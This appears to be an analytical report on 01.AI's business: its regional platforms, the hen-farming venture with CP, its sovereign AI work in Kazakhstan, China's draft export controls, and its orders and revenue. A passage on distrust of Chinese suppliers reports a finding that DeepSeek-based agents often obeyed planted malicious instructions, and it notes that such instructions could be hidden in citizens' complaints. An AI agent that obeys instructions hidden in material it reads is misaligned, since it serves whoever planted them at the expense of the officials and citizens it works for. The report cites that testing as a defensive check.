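After surveying more than 20 important local companies, 01.AI designed a shared platform with three groups of tools. The first is for building agents and fine-tuning models. The second labels data and manages its exchange between companies. The third checks the agents' inputs and outputs, with human reviewers for difficult cases. The platform supports applications for particular jobs, including a semiconductor model and assistants for managing suppliers, studying competitors and writing publicity. Yao Can, 01.AI's head of product, said a region could build the common parts once and share them,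 while the applications would grow with local demand.

That is a sensible way to spread the cost, but it is unclear from the publicity who pays whom. In a jointly built base, the city might buy the platform, provide a building and subsidies, or do both, while 01.AI might invest its own money. The value of the deal depends on which arrangement they used.

Seven companies signed up as the first tenants. Going by their names, at least four come from Shanghai, Fujian or Beijing, and the group includes an intellectual-property service and a business-park operator. They look more like suppliers than Neijiang factories buying AI. 01.AI also gave plaques to 27 partner companies. A better measure of demand would be how many of the 20-odd companies surveyed pay for an application.

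City officials spoke at the opening, though most of 01.AI's clients have not spoken publicly. Li Zhibo, the party secretary of the high-tech zone, said that 01.AI's system would certainly give the local digital economy a strong push. The mayor, Xue Xueshen, promised to open up government, manufacturing and logistics work for AI trials. These were hopes expressed on opening day. Shen Pengfei, a co-founder of 01.AI, was more careful and said that the real test would be operating the base.

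Less is known about Wuhan. 智东西's *融资数亿元，零一万物要搬去DeepSeek大本营了* (2026) places the base in Hanjiang Bay, Qiaokou district. Lee told 虎嗅 that through the projects in both cities, local governments were carrying out the national "AI+" policy of encouraging AI use across the economy. He said 01.AI supplies an agent platform, installs it privately and then promotes it to local state-owned and private companies. He gave no price or result for either city.

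Hangzhou is currently an investor but could also become a customer. Its Linping district plans to set up a venture-capital fund with 01.AI for companies in related local industries, and to issue vouchers that subsidise the development and testing of AI applications, according to Hangzhou Daily's *“牵手”零一万物总部项目 临平走出AI产业融合新路径* (2026). Jiyi (极逸), a local company and existing partner, has developed an agent with 01.AI that sets numbers in computer games, such as prices and the strength of characters, the newspaper reports. The agent is in public testing, so outsiders can try it, which is rare among 01.AI's projects.

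If companies in Linping use the district's vouchers to buy from 01.AI, those orders will be weaker evidence of demand than orders from companies spending their own money. The district would be subsidizing sales by a company it partly owns. This is common in Chinese industrial policy and isn't necessarily a bad use of public money, but investors should still ask for separate figures on these orders.

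### Twenty million hens

On 2 June 2026 01.AI and CP announced a joint venture called Wanfeng (万蜂智能). CP contributes its farms, staff and data, and 01.AI contributes software and engineers. China Business Journal put CP's flock in China at 25 million laying hens. 中华网's *永辉正大揭牌鸡蛋定向养殖基地* (2026) reports that CP's own figure in October was 21.7 million, with capacity for 380,000 tonnes of eggs a year. The higher figure may be the number of places in the hen houses, and the lower one the number of hens.

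Yang Xiaoping, who runs CP in China, explained the company's reasons for trying the software. Feeding and climate control depend on what senior farm managers have learned over decades, and CP has not managed to copy the best managers' results to all its farms, so feed use and animal deaths vary from site to site. Yang believes AI can for the first time turn that experience into something the company can store and reuse. His account is better evidence than anything 01.AI has published about its anonymous clients because it comes from a customer describing a real problem, but it doesn't show that the software works.

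Lee's case for starting with hens is persuasive. A hen house is a closed environment with standard routines, sensors can record it all day, and most mistakes are tolerable. The plan includes an agent that finds sick or unproductive birds and has a machine isolate them, an "AI farm manager" that copies good managers' decisions, and agents that match production to sales.

The financial gain comes from using less feed. Suppose CP's hens eat 2.10 kg of feed for each kilogram of eggs and the software cuts that to 2.05 kg. On 380,000 tonnes of eggs, CP would save 19,000 tonnes of feed a year. At an assumed RMB 3,000 a tonne, that is RMB 57 million, enough to pay for many engineers.

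Feed quality, disease and the weather also affect the ratio, so CP would need to compare houses that use the system with similar houses that don't, with hens of the same breed and age in both. No results are out yet, and Ning expects verification to take about a year and a half because a hen lives more than 500 days. That would be around the end of 2027, counting from the June announcement, and quite possibly after 01.AI's public share offering.

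Some of the technology already exists elsewhere. China's state broadcaster reported in *智慧养殖大有可为* (央视网, 2026) that more than 150 inspection robots from a Fujian developer were working in over 90 large chicken farms. They patrol the cages, pick out weak or unproductive hens and calculate the feed ratio. The robot is already in its seventh version, and Wanfeng's inspection agent will have to compete with it. Anything new is more likely to come from the farm manager and the link with sales, which are also the hardest parts to build.

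The two partners share profits and risks, which deals with the quarrel over blame and, unlike a fixed fee, gives 01.AI a reason to care about the hens after installation. But 01.AI now owns part of its customer, so any fees Wanfeng pays it will be weaker evidence of demand than a purchase by CP alone would be. The June reports in China Business Journal and 实况网 don't give the partners' shares or the amount they invested.

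CP's arrangement is an exception. Ning said 01.AI would form a joint venture only when the leaders on both sides fully agree, the opportunity is big enough, and the work is too complicated for a single project.

### Do clients buy 01.AI or Kai-Fu Lee?

虎嗅's July commentary compares 01.AI to a consultancy built around a star partner. Few executives refuse to see Lee, so 01.AI avoids the slow process of working its way up through purchasing departments. But clients who trust the partner may leave when the partner does, and the firm is slow to develop its own sales skills.

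At the launch, a journalist asked what 01.AI would have without Lee. He said his main job was to approach top executives, but his team was winning more and more cases on its own. He added that he was healthy and had no plans to retire.

This has some merit. 实况网 credits Ning with driving the CP venture, and Gao Mingyu, the deputy general manager for China, signed the agreements with the Neijiang tenants. Yet Lee was a leading speaker at both events. The sales method he describes makes the problem worse, because it requires someone who can get a meeting with the person at the top. 01.AI has also lost at least six senior executives in three years, according to 虎嗅's June commentary. Executives like these might have taken over that role.

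Lee's reply is probably true of smaller contracts but doubtful for the largest ones. 01.AI could clear this up by disclosing what share of its orders, by value, came from clients Lee had not met before they signed. A count of contracts wouldn't be enough, because the team could win 30 small ones without Lee while he brought in two that made up most of the value.

A young company can survive depending on its founder's contacts, and many good firms started that way. The risk comes at renewal, when the client's staff know whether the software is useful and no longer need Lee to vouch for it. If a client worked mainly with the engineers and then paid for a second project, that would be better evidence of the software's usefulness than any introduction Lee can arrange.

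### Does custom work scale?

The July commentary also criticizes how 01.AI delivers its projects. The company says it wants to avoid the fate of earlier Chinese AI companies, which took on long custom projects and waited for payment, but its engineers still fit each system to one client by hand. The June commentary adds that clients' demands tend to grow during a project, while the price may not increase.

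Lee told 虎嗅 that AI has made custom software cheap, so turning a demonstration into something a client can use may take a day, a week or a month or two. In July he said that AI writes 90% of the code at 01.AI. He also argues that a mine and a bank are different businesses with similar management problems, so 01.AI can reuse much of what it builds for one chief executive when it works for the next.

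The first answer is correct about code but doesn't account for the other work in a project. Suppose a project takes 300 engineer-days, 120 of them spent writing software and 180 on interviews, access to data, agreeing on definitions, testing and training. If AI makes the programming five times as fast, those 120 days shrink to 24 and the project takes 204 days, a saving of 32%. Even if programming took no time, the other 180 days would remain. Agents can help with some of that work, for example by reading old documents and proposing definitions, but they can't speed up a finance director's approval of access to data.

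Cheap programming also helps others besides 01.AI, including its clients' own staff. A company that once needed 01.AI to build a supplier-management assistant may now build an adequate one itself.

Reuse is the better answer, because a competitor can't download what 01.AI learned on 50 projects, but it also has the least public evidence behind it. According to the October publicity, 01.AI's long-term value depends on making each delivery more efficient than the one before.

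Engineer-days per project would be the most direct measure of reuse. If the first insurer's project took 600 engineer-days, the second 400 and the third 300 for systems of similar size, that would be strong evidence of reuse. The count has to include partners' engineers, or 01.AI could lower it by passing work to some of its 27 plaque-holding partners. It also has to adjust for project size, perhaps by counting days per connected system, because later projects may be smaller.

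How fast the company can grow would depend on how many working days each project takes. If half of its 240 staff worked as field engineers, they would have about 26,400 working days a year, enough for 13 projects at 2,000 days each or nearly 53 at 500 days each.

01.AI plans to take the applications it tests in Neijiang to other industrial areas in south-west China, which should give an early indication of whether it has a product or a consultancy. The supplier assistant is a good test because almost every manufacturer has suppliers. 01.AI will have a product if the assistant is running in a second city within a few weeks, with the same code and new data connections. If engineers have to work on site for another three months, the company will be a consultancy with good software tools, which can be a decent business but needs more people for each new client.

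## The half of the business outside China

Lee told Bloomberg in July 2026 that about half of 01.AI's business came from outside China. If he meant revenue, and revenue was still at its 2025 level of RMB 250 million, foreign clients were paying about RMB 125 million a year. If he meant the RMB 1.5 billion of contracts that 虎嗅 reported for 2026, foreign contracts were worth about RMB 750 million, much of it for work 01.AI had not yet done.

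### Half of what?

The press reports paraphrased Lee and differ on the word he used. The Next Web and Semafor have "business", while 信報 has "revenue" (收入). Lee probably said "business", because a translator could easily turn that into "revenue", while two English-language writers are less likely to have both replaced a precise word with a vague one. The figure could therefore refer to orders, revenue or something looser, so it isn't a sound basis for calculating foreign revenue.

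Semafor's version also mentions "international clients", but the work for them may be in China. CP Group is Thai, for example, but the hens in its venture with 01.AI are in China. If 01.AI classifies clients by headquarters, some of the half it counts as foreign comes from work done in China. International accounting standards require a listed company to separate domestic from foreign revenue and explain how it assigns each, so a prospectus should include both the split and the method.

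The regions are not much clearer. The Next Web lists Asia, Europe and South America, and 信報 lists Europe and Asia. Yet Lee said at the 7 July product launch that Europe and the United States were not priority markets, according to 澎湃新闻's *李开复：AI迈入决策时代，一号位主导推进AI将改善经营业绩表现* (2026). He preferred countries in China's Belt and Road programme, especially those Palantir had not reached. In the Bloomberg interview, he ruled out the United States altogether. 01.AI may have a few European clients it did not seek out, perhaps through Lee's contacts. It has not named a client in Europe or South America, and most of what outsiders can check about its foreign business concerns Kazakhstan.

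### What a government buys

Sovereign AI is AI that a state controls and can run on its own territory, with local data and language. 01.AI's home page, *Make AI Work*, advertises it as a separate line and mentions "sovereign model training". Governments want it because they expect to run schools, tax offices and security systems on language models. ISSAI, the institute that made KazLLM, describes such models as basic digital infrastructure.

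*The AI-Enabled State*, by Lee, Tuleushin and Madiyev, gives the fullest account of the product. Kanysh Tuleushin is a senior official in Kazakhstan's presidential administration and Zhaslan Madiyev is the deputy prime minister in charge of AI, so the seller and the buyer wrote it together. It is a good source on their plans, though weak evidence that any of them work.

Kazakhstan has connected more than 100 government databases on one platform, which it already uses to identify poor households and notify them of benefits they have not claimed. Companies must store personal data in databases on Kazakh territory, a requirement that Kazakhstan tightened from 2025, and can send it abroad only under certain conditions, such as the person's consent. *哈萨克斯坦人工智能行业发展研究报告* (2026), a study by 李毓博 and 杨成 meant for Shanghai companies, concludes that a supplier can't develop a system in China and run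 it remotely from there. It needs local partners, installation and maintenance. This favours 01.AI, whose usual product is private deployment.

The state has the hardware for this in its alem.cloud supercomputer, which has 512 Nvidia H200 chips. AlemLLM, which supplies the language layer, needs eight of those chips when uncompressed, so the cluster could hold 64 copies if it did nothing else.

The top layer consists of agents, and Lee and colleagues list four that the government has piloted. One helps people use the state's mobile services, a second sorts citizens' complaints, a third answers legal questions and a fourth helps with tax returns. Lee and colleagues don't say who built the agents, so it would be wrong to credit 01.AI with all four.

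The more ambitious software is still a plan. An "AI Chief of Staff" would log what officials promise and compare it with government data, to stop them reporting progress they haven't made. This is very close to Boss AI's promise ledger, but applied to ministers instead of managers. A group of agents would also debate each policy before the government adopts it. The plan's claim that this "fundamentally eliminates cognitive blind spots" is stronger than the experiments on agent debate support.

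### A head of state as the sponsor

In Kazakhstan, 01.AI's top-executive method extends to the president. Lee is a non-staff adviser to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev and a member of the AI Development Council, which Tokayev chairs, according to Silk Way TV's *Kazakh President meets global IT industry leaders*. He gave a keynote speech at the council's meeting on 4 May 2026, according to Akorda's *President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev held the second meeting of the AI Development Council* (2026).

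A presidential decree on AI in secondary schools provided for the use of Lee's recommendations and gave the government until 1 June 2026 to propose a pilot project, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakh President signs decree on introducing AI into secondary education system*. Lee's company, 01.AI, is now building the platform for a rural school pilot, so it is supplying a state that Lee advised on what it needed.

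This overlap doesn't make the project a bad one. Few people know as much about AI as Lee, and a government that wants such people on its council has to accept that most of them have commercial interests. But China's procurement rules limit such overlaps, for good reason. The school contract would be much better evidence of 01.AI's competitiveness if other companies had a fair chance to win it.

The local partner also has good connections. On 30 June, Ак Жайық's *Бывший вице-министр Дмитрий Мун возглавил компанию по созданию казахстанского ИИ* reported that Dmitry Mun, a former vice-minister, had become chief executive of Q.AI, a joint project of Kazakhstan and 01.AI to build local language models. In August, Mun (2026), in *DIGITAL QAZAQSTAN*, described more than 20 years of experience in government technology and exports to Tajikistan, Togo and Sierra Leone. Q.AI was a few months old at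 most, so this record must belong to the people or organisations behind it. If they bring their foreign contacts, Q.AI could become 01.AI's route into other countries.

| Work in Kazakhstan | 01.AI's part | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AlemLLM | Technical support, and a joint launch | Released in 2025; anyone can download it |
| Q.AI | Partner in the joint venture | Chief executive in place since June 2026 |
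| Rural schools | Builds the teaching platform with the state | Ten schools from September 2026 |
| Energy ministry | Signed a memorandum on AI agents for the sector | Memorandum only |
| Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund | Discussed using several agents to advise on investments | Talks in February 2026 |

The first row lists a finished product. *Kazakhstan, Sinovation Ventures discuss AI and startup ecosystem dev't* (Usmanova, 2025) reports that Tokayev heard about the product's joint launch that October. The last row lists only a meeting. *Nurlan Zhakupov met with Kai-Fu Lee, CEO of Sinovation Ventures and 01ai* (Samruk-Kazyna, 2026) refers to "the potential for developing a strategic partnership", which suggests that nothing had been signed.

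01.AI has published no contract values for this work. Any fees it earns from Q.AI will raise the same problem as those from the chicken venture, because 01.AI is a partner in the company that pays them.

### The school pilot

The school project is the part most likely to affect ordinary people. A pilot of Kazakhstan's national AI education platform began on 1 September in ten small rural schools in the Pavlodar and Kyzylorda regions, according to Astana TV's *Қазақстанда ауыл мектептеріне арналған ұлттық ЖИ-білім беру платформасының пилоттық жобасы іске қосылды* (2026). *Was will Chinas KI in Kasachstans Schulen?* (Dobler, 2026) identifies 01.AI as the company building the platform with Kazakhstan. 01.AI calls the format "dual-teacher", which presumably means the software teaches alongside the teacher in the room.

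That could help a village school that can't find a mathematics specialist. The Times of Central Asia reported before the launch that fourth-grade classes would use the software in Kazakh and Russian for mathematics, digital literacy, their native language and AI. The plan was to expand to 50 schools in November, add 300 in January 2027 and eventually reach 500. Kazakhstan has more than 2,600 small rural schools, so the first ten schools are about 0.4% of the total and the 500 planned would be about 19%.

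Ten schools are enough to find out whether the internet connection holds and the children can follow the Kazakh, but too few to show whether anyone learns more. If each has ten fourth-graders, the first stage covers 100 children, and one excellent or absent teacher could change the average. The January expansion is a much better opportunity to measure learning, because officials could draw lots to decide which of the remaining schools start in January and which later, then give both groups the same mathematics test in the spring. This would cost little, because the state has to stagger the installation anyway.

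The schedule makes that sort of patience unlikely. Going from ten schools to 350 in about four months leaves almost no time to learn from the first ten, and the president has signed a decree and will probably want the schools to open on time.

More than 350,000 teachers in Kazakhstan have received some training in using AI, The Times of Central Asia reported. They need it to run lessons, but the country will also need a few dozen engineers who can retrain the model, repair broken data connections and install security updates. Without those engineers, Kazakhstan could still depend on Beijing for that work, however many teachers it trains.

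### Why these markets attract 01.AI

Lee sees a market abroad because many countries are behind in using AI and the biggest foreign suppliers don't bother with them. 证券时报's *创新工场李开复：中国AI企业迎来出海最好时刻* (2026) reports him saying that many countries hardly know about agents and are still in the chatbot era. He also said that Chinese open models may cost a third or even a tenth as much as American ones, while being only slightly weaker.

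Availability is a better argument for DeepSeek's models than price. Anyone can copy the weights for free, while OpenAI and Anthropic don't hand over their best models for a ministry to install in its own building. The price gap helps less than it seems to, because a government that runs a downloaded model pays for chips, electricity and engineers, which cost the same whichever country the weights came from.

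Foreign clients may also be better customers. Chinese companies are notoriously reluctant to pay for yearly software subscriptions, and Lee complains that they choose the lowest bidder. A subscription would suit 01.AI much better than another custom project. But its known work in Kazakhstan consists of a joint venture, a pilot and a memorandum, so there is no public sign yet that foreign clients pay 01.AI by subscription.

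01.AI does have rivals in Kazakhstan. In November 2025 OpenAI and Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group, agreed with the government to give 165,000 educators access to ChatGPT Edu, with support for Kazakh and Russian. That was almost a year before 01.AI reached its ten schools. Freedom also plans a $2 billion AI centre with Nvidia. Presight, from the United Arab Emirates, worked on the national supercomputer and took part in Astana's smart-city project, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Olzhas Bektenov Discussed Cooperation in the Development of AI Infrastructure*. 李毓博 and 杨成 warn Shanghai companies that Kazakhstan is not an empty market.

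Sources disagree even about AlemLLM's status. Lee and colleagues call it Kazakhstan's most prominent model, but *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, by Assel Bitabar for the British defence think tank RUSI, identifies KazLLM and Sherkala as the two flagship Kazakh-language models. Both started from Meta's weights.

Lee may be right about poorer and smaller countries, where a supplier with 240 employees can get a minister's full attention. He has discussed AI education with Azerbaijan's president, for example. But these countries also have smaller budgets, and countries rich enough to pay for sovereign AI tend to attract all the other suppliers.

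### Distrust of a Chinese supplier

Private deployment reduces buyers' worries about the model more than their worries about the company.

Most early restrictions concerned data that DeepSeek's own app sent to China. In early 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and Australia banned its products from government devices. A copy of the model on a server with no outside connection doesn't send anything to DeepSeek, so it avoids the main objection, though a broadly worded ban may still cover it.

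Running the model locally doesn't fix its behaviour, though. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents using one of DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to obey planted malicious instructions than agents using leading American models. This matters for an agent that reads citizens' complaints, because anyone can hide instructions in a complaint. The center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often. The tested models are now old, and the center is part of a government that wants American AI to win. A client should repeat the tests in its own language on the exact model it plans to install, rather than accept or dismiss the results.

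The company is harder to test. Its forward-deployed engineers need access to the client's most sensitive systems, and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. 01.AI may never receive such a request, but it can't guarantee that to a foreign government. Hangzhou's investment makes a Chinese local government a shareholder, and 01.AI is dismantling its offshore holding structure before its planned listing in Hong Kong. These moves make sense for a company that needs money, but they also make it look more Chinese to a foreign security service.

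Non-Chinese companies that install the same free models have an advantage with buyers who like DeepSeek but distrust Chinese suppliers. Fireworks AI, a Californian company, runs Chinese open models for large businesses abroad and has passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, the investor Cynthia Zhang told Yicai Global (*Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals*, 2026). The popularity of Chinese models abroad is therefore weak evidence of demand for 01.AI.

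Gu Zhaoqin, a lawyer quoted in the same article, considers data compliance a major obstacle for Chinese AI companies abroad, and attributes it partly to genuine privacy concerns and partly to protectionism. 01.AI can ease the privacy concerns by keeping data local and allowing audits, but it can't do much about protectionism.

Language also limits the business. 01.AI's engineers learn a client's unwritten rules through long conversations with accountants and plant managers. Few Chinese AI engineers can do that comfortably in English, and far fewer in Arabic. If half of 01.AI's staff worked in the field and half of those were abroad, it would have 60 people for Asia, Europe and South America. A local venture such as Q.AI can hire people who speak Kazakh and Russian, but 01.AI then has to share the profit and teach its methods to others.

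### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access to them through websites, apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

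No final list was publicly known by early December 2026. Until one takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explained in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The following is therefore an estimate of where 01.AI's products would fall.

| What the foreign client receives | Already public? | Likely position under the draft |
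|---|---|---|
| Released weights of DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM or AlemLLM | Yes | Exempt |
| Weights fine-tuned for that client | No | Covered if the model meets the final definition of a restricted one |
| Wanzhi or Wance on the client's own machines | No | The most exposed, because the list includes agent technologies |
| A model used through a website or API | No | Outside |
| The client's own ontology | No | Probably outside, because it mostly contains the client's information |

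Fine-tuned weights are a more difficult case. LoRA adds a small trained correction to a base model that is already public. 01.AI's engineers could train that correction on the client's machines in Astana, so that no unpublished weights left China. But Chinese law also counts technical services and the transfer of know-how as technology exports, so the engineers' work might need a licence even if the correction did not.

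The exemption for remote access is nearly useless to 01.AI because Kazakhstan's data law pushes suppliers to install their systems locally, and the Chinese draft covers local installation. Selling access from servers in Beijing would make dealing with the Chinese ministry easier but dealing with the Kazakh authorities much harder. Publishing Wance as open source could also simplify the licence, but it would let anyone copy software that 01.AI hopes to charge for.

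An outright ban on such sales seems unlikely, because Beijing wants Chinese AI to spread abroad and software that reminds a manager about a late delivery is not a strategic secret. Delays are more likely. If each major update needed a new registration or licence, a foreign client might wait weeks for a fix that a client in Wuhan got the same day. 01.AI should have to say in its contracts who bears the risk of delay and whether security fixes count as new exports.

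### How sovereign is the customer?

Tokayev told the council in May that national independence depends on control over computing power, data and communication channels. Kazakhstan keeps its data in the country under its own laws, but it has less control over the other two. Both national supercomputers use American chips, and RUSI reports that the first was late because Kazakhstan had to wait for a US export licence. Kazakhtelecom, the main telecoms company, has signed up to connect remote schools and villages through Amazon's satellites.

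The supercomputer that Lee and colleagues call a "physical fortress of computation" runs on imported chips. The United States can't easily take back chips that are already in Astana, but it can refuse the next order or attach conditions, quite possibly about Chinese companies working on the machines. 01.AI's position in Kazakhstan therefore depends partly on the US government, which its founder has given up on as a customer.

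Kazakhstan's policy is to avoid depending on any one supplier. RUSI notes that in the summer of 2026 Kazakhstan joined both the American Pax Silica initiative on AI supply chains and a new Chinese-led AI organisation, and was then the only country in both. This is sensible for a state that makes neither chips nor leading models, and it works well when the suppliers' products are interchangeable, as AlemLLM and KazLLM roughly are.

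An ontology is harder to replace, because once 01.AI has recorded which official approves which payment and connected agents to a hundred databases, another supplier would need months to take over. The AI Chief of Staff would be the most sensitive case, since whoever maintains it could learn which ministers had broken their promises to the president, and an audit of the weights would not reveal that kind of access.

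A government can limit its dependence on 01.AI in the contract. It can demand the source code, the right to change it, and an ontology format that other software can read. It can also refuse remote logins and have its own staff test and install every update. Then it can ask 01.AI's people to leave for a month and see whether the system still works. AlemLLM would probably pass this test today, because its weights and installation instructions are public and its Apache licence does not expire. The school platform's result depends on how many of the people who understand it work for Q.AI in Astana rather than for 01.AI in Beijing.

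## Orders, revenue and the path to profit

In 2025 01.AI signed contracts worth about RMB 500 million and booked audited revenue of RMB 250 million, 虎嗅 reported in May 2026. Revenue includes only what accounting rules let the company count as earned that year. How much cash its clients paid is not public. The company's publicity is mostly about signed orders, which are easier to increase than revenue or cash receipts.

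| Figure | Amount | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2024 | Over RMB 100 million | Company statement to 36Kr, early 2025 |
| Orders, 2025 | About RMB 500 million | Press report, May 2026 |
| Revenue, 2025 | RMB 250 million | Same report, which calls it audited |
| Orders counted by May 2026 | Over RMB 1.5 billion | Same report |
| Order target for 2026 | RMB 1.5–2 billion | Lee's speech to staff, May 2026 |
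| Recurring share of the RMB 1.5 billion | Nearly half | Critical commentary, June 2026 |
| Staff | About 240 | Lee, July 2026 |
| Annual staff costs | RMB 200–300 million | Industry estimate in the June commentary |

Only the 2025 revenue is said to have been audited, and the accounts are unpublished. The cost estimate is a minimum because it covers only staff. It leaves out the computing power for fine-tuning and running models, servers bought for clients, subcontractors, travel and rent.

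### Booking half of the orders

虎嗅's June commentary treats the 50% for 2025 as a conversion rate and applies it to RMB 1.5 billion of orders to get RMB 700–800 million of revenue, much of it spread over later years. This is too crude, because contracts produce revenue for several years after they are signed, so part of each year's revenue comes from older contracts.

The ratio of revenue to new contracts can change a lot from year to year, as it did at Beijing Zhongke Wenge, a close competitor. Scientists from the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded Wenge in 2017, and it sells decision software built on an ontology to government bodies, media groups and companies. Its June 2026 listing document for a Hong Kong share sale contains most of the figures that 01.AI keeps private. Wenge signed RMB 529 million of new contracts in 2025, about as much as 01.AI, and booked RMB 405 million of revenue,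 a ratio of 77%. In 2024 the ratio was 104%.

Wenge's ratio fell when its orders jumped, and 01.AI's orders were probably growing even faster, so a ratio of 50% is not by itself a sign of trouble. Unless clients cancel, at least RMB 250 million of 01.AI's 2025 orders should become revenue in 2026 or later.

### Reached, or still a target?

It is unclear whether the RMB 1.5 billion is the value of contracts already won in 2026 or the target for the year. 虎嗅 wrote in May that orders had "doubled" to more than that amount. But in the speech it published with the report, Lee told staff that they must win RMB 1.5–2 billion of contracts that year, which suggests they had not yet done so. The introduction to 虎嗅's June interview gives RMB 1.5 billion as the value of 2026 contracts so far, but the interviewer then calls it the year's target. At the end of October, company publicity carried by 财经网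 still described it as a target, citing earlier press reports.

Perhaps the May count was cumulative. If 01.AI had signed RMB 1 billion in 2026, double the 2025 figure, the two-year total would be RMB 1.5 billion, and the company would not yet have reached its target for 2026 alone. However, that contradicts the June introduction. The count may also include framework agreements, which state a large sum but commit the client to little. A company that had passed its annual target by May would normally say so in October, so it is safer to treat the RMB 1.5 billion as a target.

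The growth figures are easier to reconcile. Lee told Bloomberg in July that orders had grown three to four times, according to *李开复：不止于“中国版Palantir”，零一万物想重新定义企业AI服务的边界* (贝, 2026). Three to four times RMB 500 million is RMB 1.5–2 billion, which matches the target range. The "threefold" in other reports is the lower end of Lee's range. Read strictly, the Chinese phrase means an increase *of* three to four times, to RMB 2–2.5 billion, but many writers use it loosely. The fivefold figure is 01.AI's claim about its own sales software and has no stated period.

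01.AI's target of RMB 1.5 billion in orders is large for this market. In Wenge's document, a consultancy that Wenge hired estimates the whole Chinese market for decision software based on large models at RMB 3.9 billion in 2025, and ranks Wenge first with a tenth of it. The target equals 38% of that market, although about half of 01.AI's business is abroad and its contracts may run for years. Wenge's 42 most important customers paid it an average of about RMB 6.5 million in 2025, and the largest paid about RMB 77 million, so contracts of the size 01.AI needs exist but are rare.

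### What RMB 1.5 billion of orders could become

虎嗅's June commentary says that nearly half of the orders are "ARR", which normally means annual recurring revenue, the amount subscriptions bring in each year. If that were the meaning here, 01.AI would be earning around RMB 700 million a year from subscriptions alone, several times its staff costs, and would already be very profitable. Since Lee doesn't expect a break-even quarter before 2027, the term almost certainly refers to the value of subscription contracts over their whole term.

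01.AI has not published how long its contracts run or how quickly it delivers the work, so the terms in this example are assumed. Suppose half of the RMB 1.5 billion is three-year subscriptions and half is projects, and the company delivers 50% of the project work in the first year.

- Subscriptions: RMB 750 million ÷ 3 = RMB 250 million
- Projects: RMB 750 million × 50% = RMB 375 million
- First-year revenue: RMB 625 million

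If 01.AI delivers the remaining project work in the second year, it books RMB 625 million again. In the third year only RMB 250 million is left, so it needs new orders long before then.

The example also assumes that every contract starts on 1 January. Contracts signed later in the year or delivered slowly bring in less revenue that year. The last column deducts RMB 300 million in staff costs, the top of the estimated range.

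| Assumption | Subscriptions | Projects | First-year revenue | Left after staff costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All start on 1 January, 50% of project work delivered | 250 | 375 | 625 | 325 |
| Subscriptions start in mid-year on average, 50% delivered | 125 | 375 | 500 | 200 |
| Subscriptions start in mid-year, 30% delivered | 125 | 225 | 350 | 50 |

(All amounts are in RMB million.)

The same orders leave RMB 325 million in the first case and RMB 50 million in the last, before the cost of servers, travel and subcontractors. If a few large clients take six months longer to accept their systems, the delay could make the difference between a profit and a loss for the year. Contract values in China also usually include value-added tax, which revenue does not, so the real figures would be several per cent lower.

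Subscriptions would make revenue steadier, and a share near half would be unusual. Wenge earned 14% of its 2025 revenue from subscriptions and 73% from software installed on clients' own machines. But a subscription recurs only if the client renews, and 01.AI began selling to companies in earnest in 2025, so few of its longer contracts can have come up for renewal. Wenge kept only 55% of its 2024 customers in 2025, but those who stayed spent so much more that revenue from the whole 2024 group rose by 40%. 01.AI could publish the same two figures without naming its clients.

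### Why companies that sell AI projects lose money

01.AI says it wants to avoid the reliance on custom projects of earlier AI companies such as SenseTime and CloudWalk, which both started in facial recognition. Here are their 2024 results, from 虎嗅's July commentary, next to Wenge's for 2025.

| Company | Revenue (RMB million) | Net loss (RMB million) | Loss per RMB 1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
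| SenseTime, 2024 | 3,770 | 4,306 | 1.14 |
| CloudWalk, 2024 | 398 | 696 | 1.75 |
| Wenge, 2025 | 405 | 166 | 0.41 |

SenseTime has reduced its losses since 2024, and custom projects weren't the only cause of that year's losses. The company also spent more on research in 2024 than it earned in revenue, an expense 01.AI has largely avoided. Wenge is the better comparison for 01.AI because it sells a similar product and had similar orders.

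For every RMB 100 of revenue in 2025, Wenge spent RMB 49 delivering the work. That left a gross margin of 51%, which is respectable for a company that installs software on site. But it also spent RMB 46 on research, RMB 33 on administration and RMB 23 on sales, which together came to RMB 102. Other income covered some of the shortfall, leaving a loss of RMB 41.

A project company can become more efficient, as Wenge did between 2023 and 2025. Its average time from signing a contract to the client's acceptance of an installed system fell from 185 days to 80. Its gross margin rose from 44% to 51%, and its loss shrank from 104% of revenue to 41%. 01.AI promises this kind of improvement from reusing its work, but Wenge took two years to achieve it and still expected to lose money in 2026.

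Wenge's clients were paying more slowly. Unpaid bills rose by 48% in 2025, to RMB 248 million, while revenue rose by 28%. At the end of the year, unpaid bills equalled 224 days of revenue, up from 181 days two years earlier, though some of the increase may come from a media business that Wenge bought. Clients owed it more than five times as much as they had paid in advance. Its operations used RMB 188 million of cash, more than in either of the previous two years, although its loss shrank relative to revenue.

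Old bills are the most worrying because many never get paid. 虎嗅 reports that in 2025 SenseTime was still owed over RMB 3.3 billion in bills more than three years old, almost nine-tenths of its 2024 revenue. A company books revenue when the client accepts the work, so if the client doesn't pay, the loss appears years later, after the company has published good results.

01.AI could face the same shortage of cash even if it makes a profit. Wenge's customers owed it 61% of its annual revenue. At the same ratio, if 01.AI's revenue grew from RMB 250 million to the RMB 625 million in the example, the amount its customers owed would rise from about RMB 150 million to RMB 380 million. 01.AI would have to find that extra RMB 230 million, roughly a year of wages, to pay its staff while it waited for customers to pay. Local governments are among its few identifiable customers, and many Chinese local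 governments are short of money.

Having the client's chief executive as a sponsor may help 01.AI get its bills paid, but the company's own incentives do little to encourage collection. Lee did not mention collecting payment in his May speech, where he announced bonuses, starting from a pool of RMB 1 million, for the largest contract, the highest gross margin, the best recurring revenue and a category of products he called "three highs".

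### What cheaper models change

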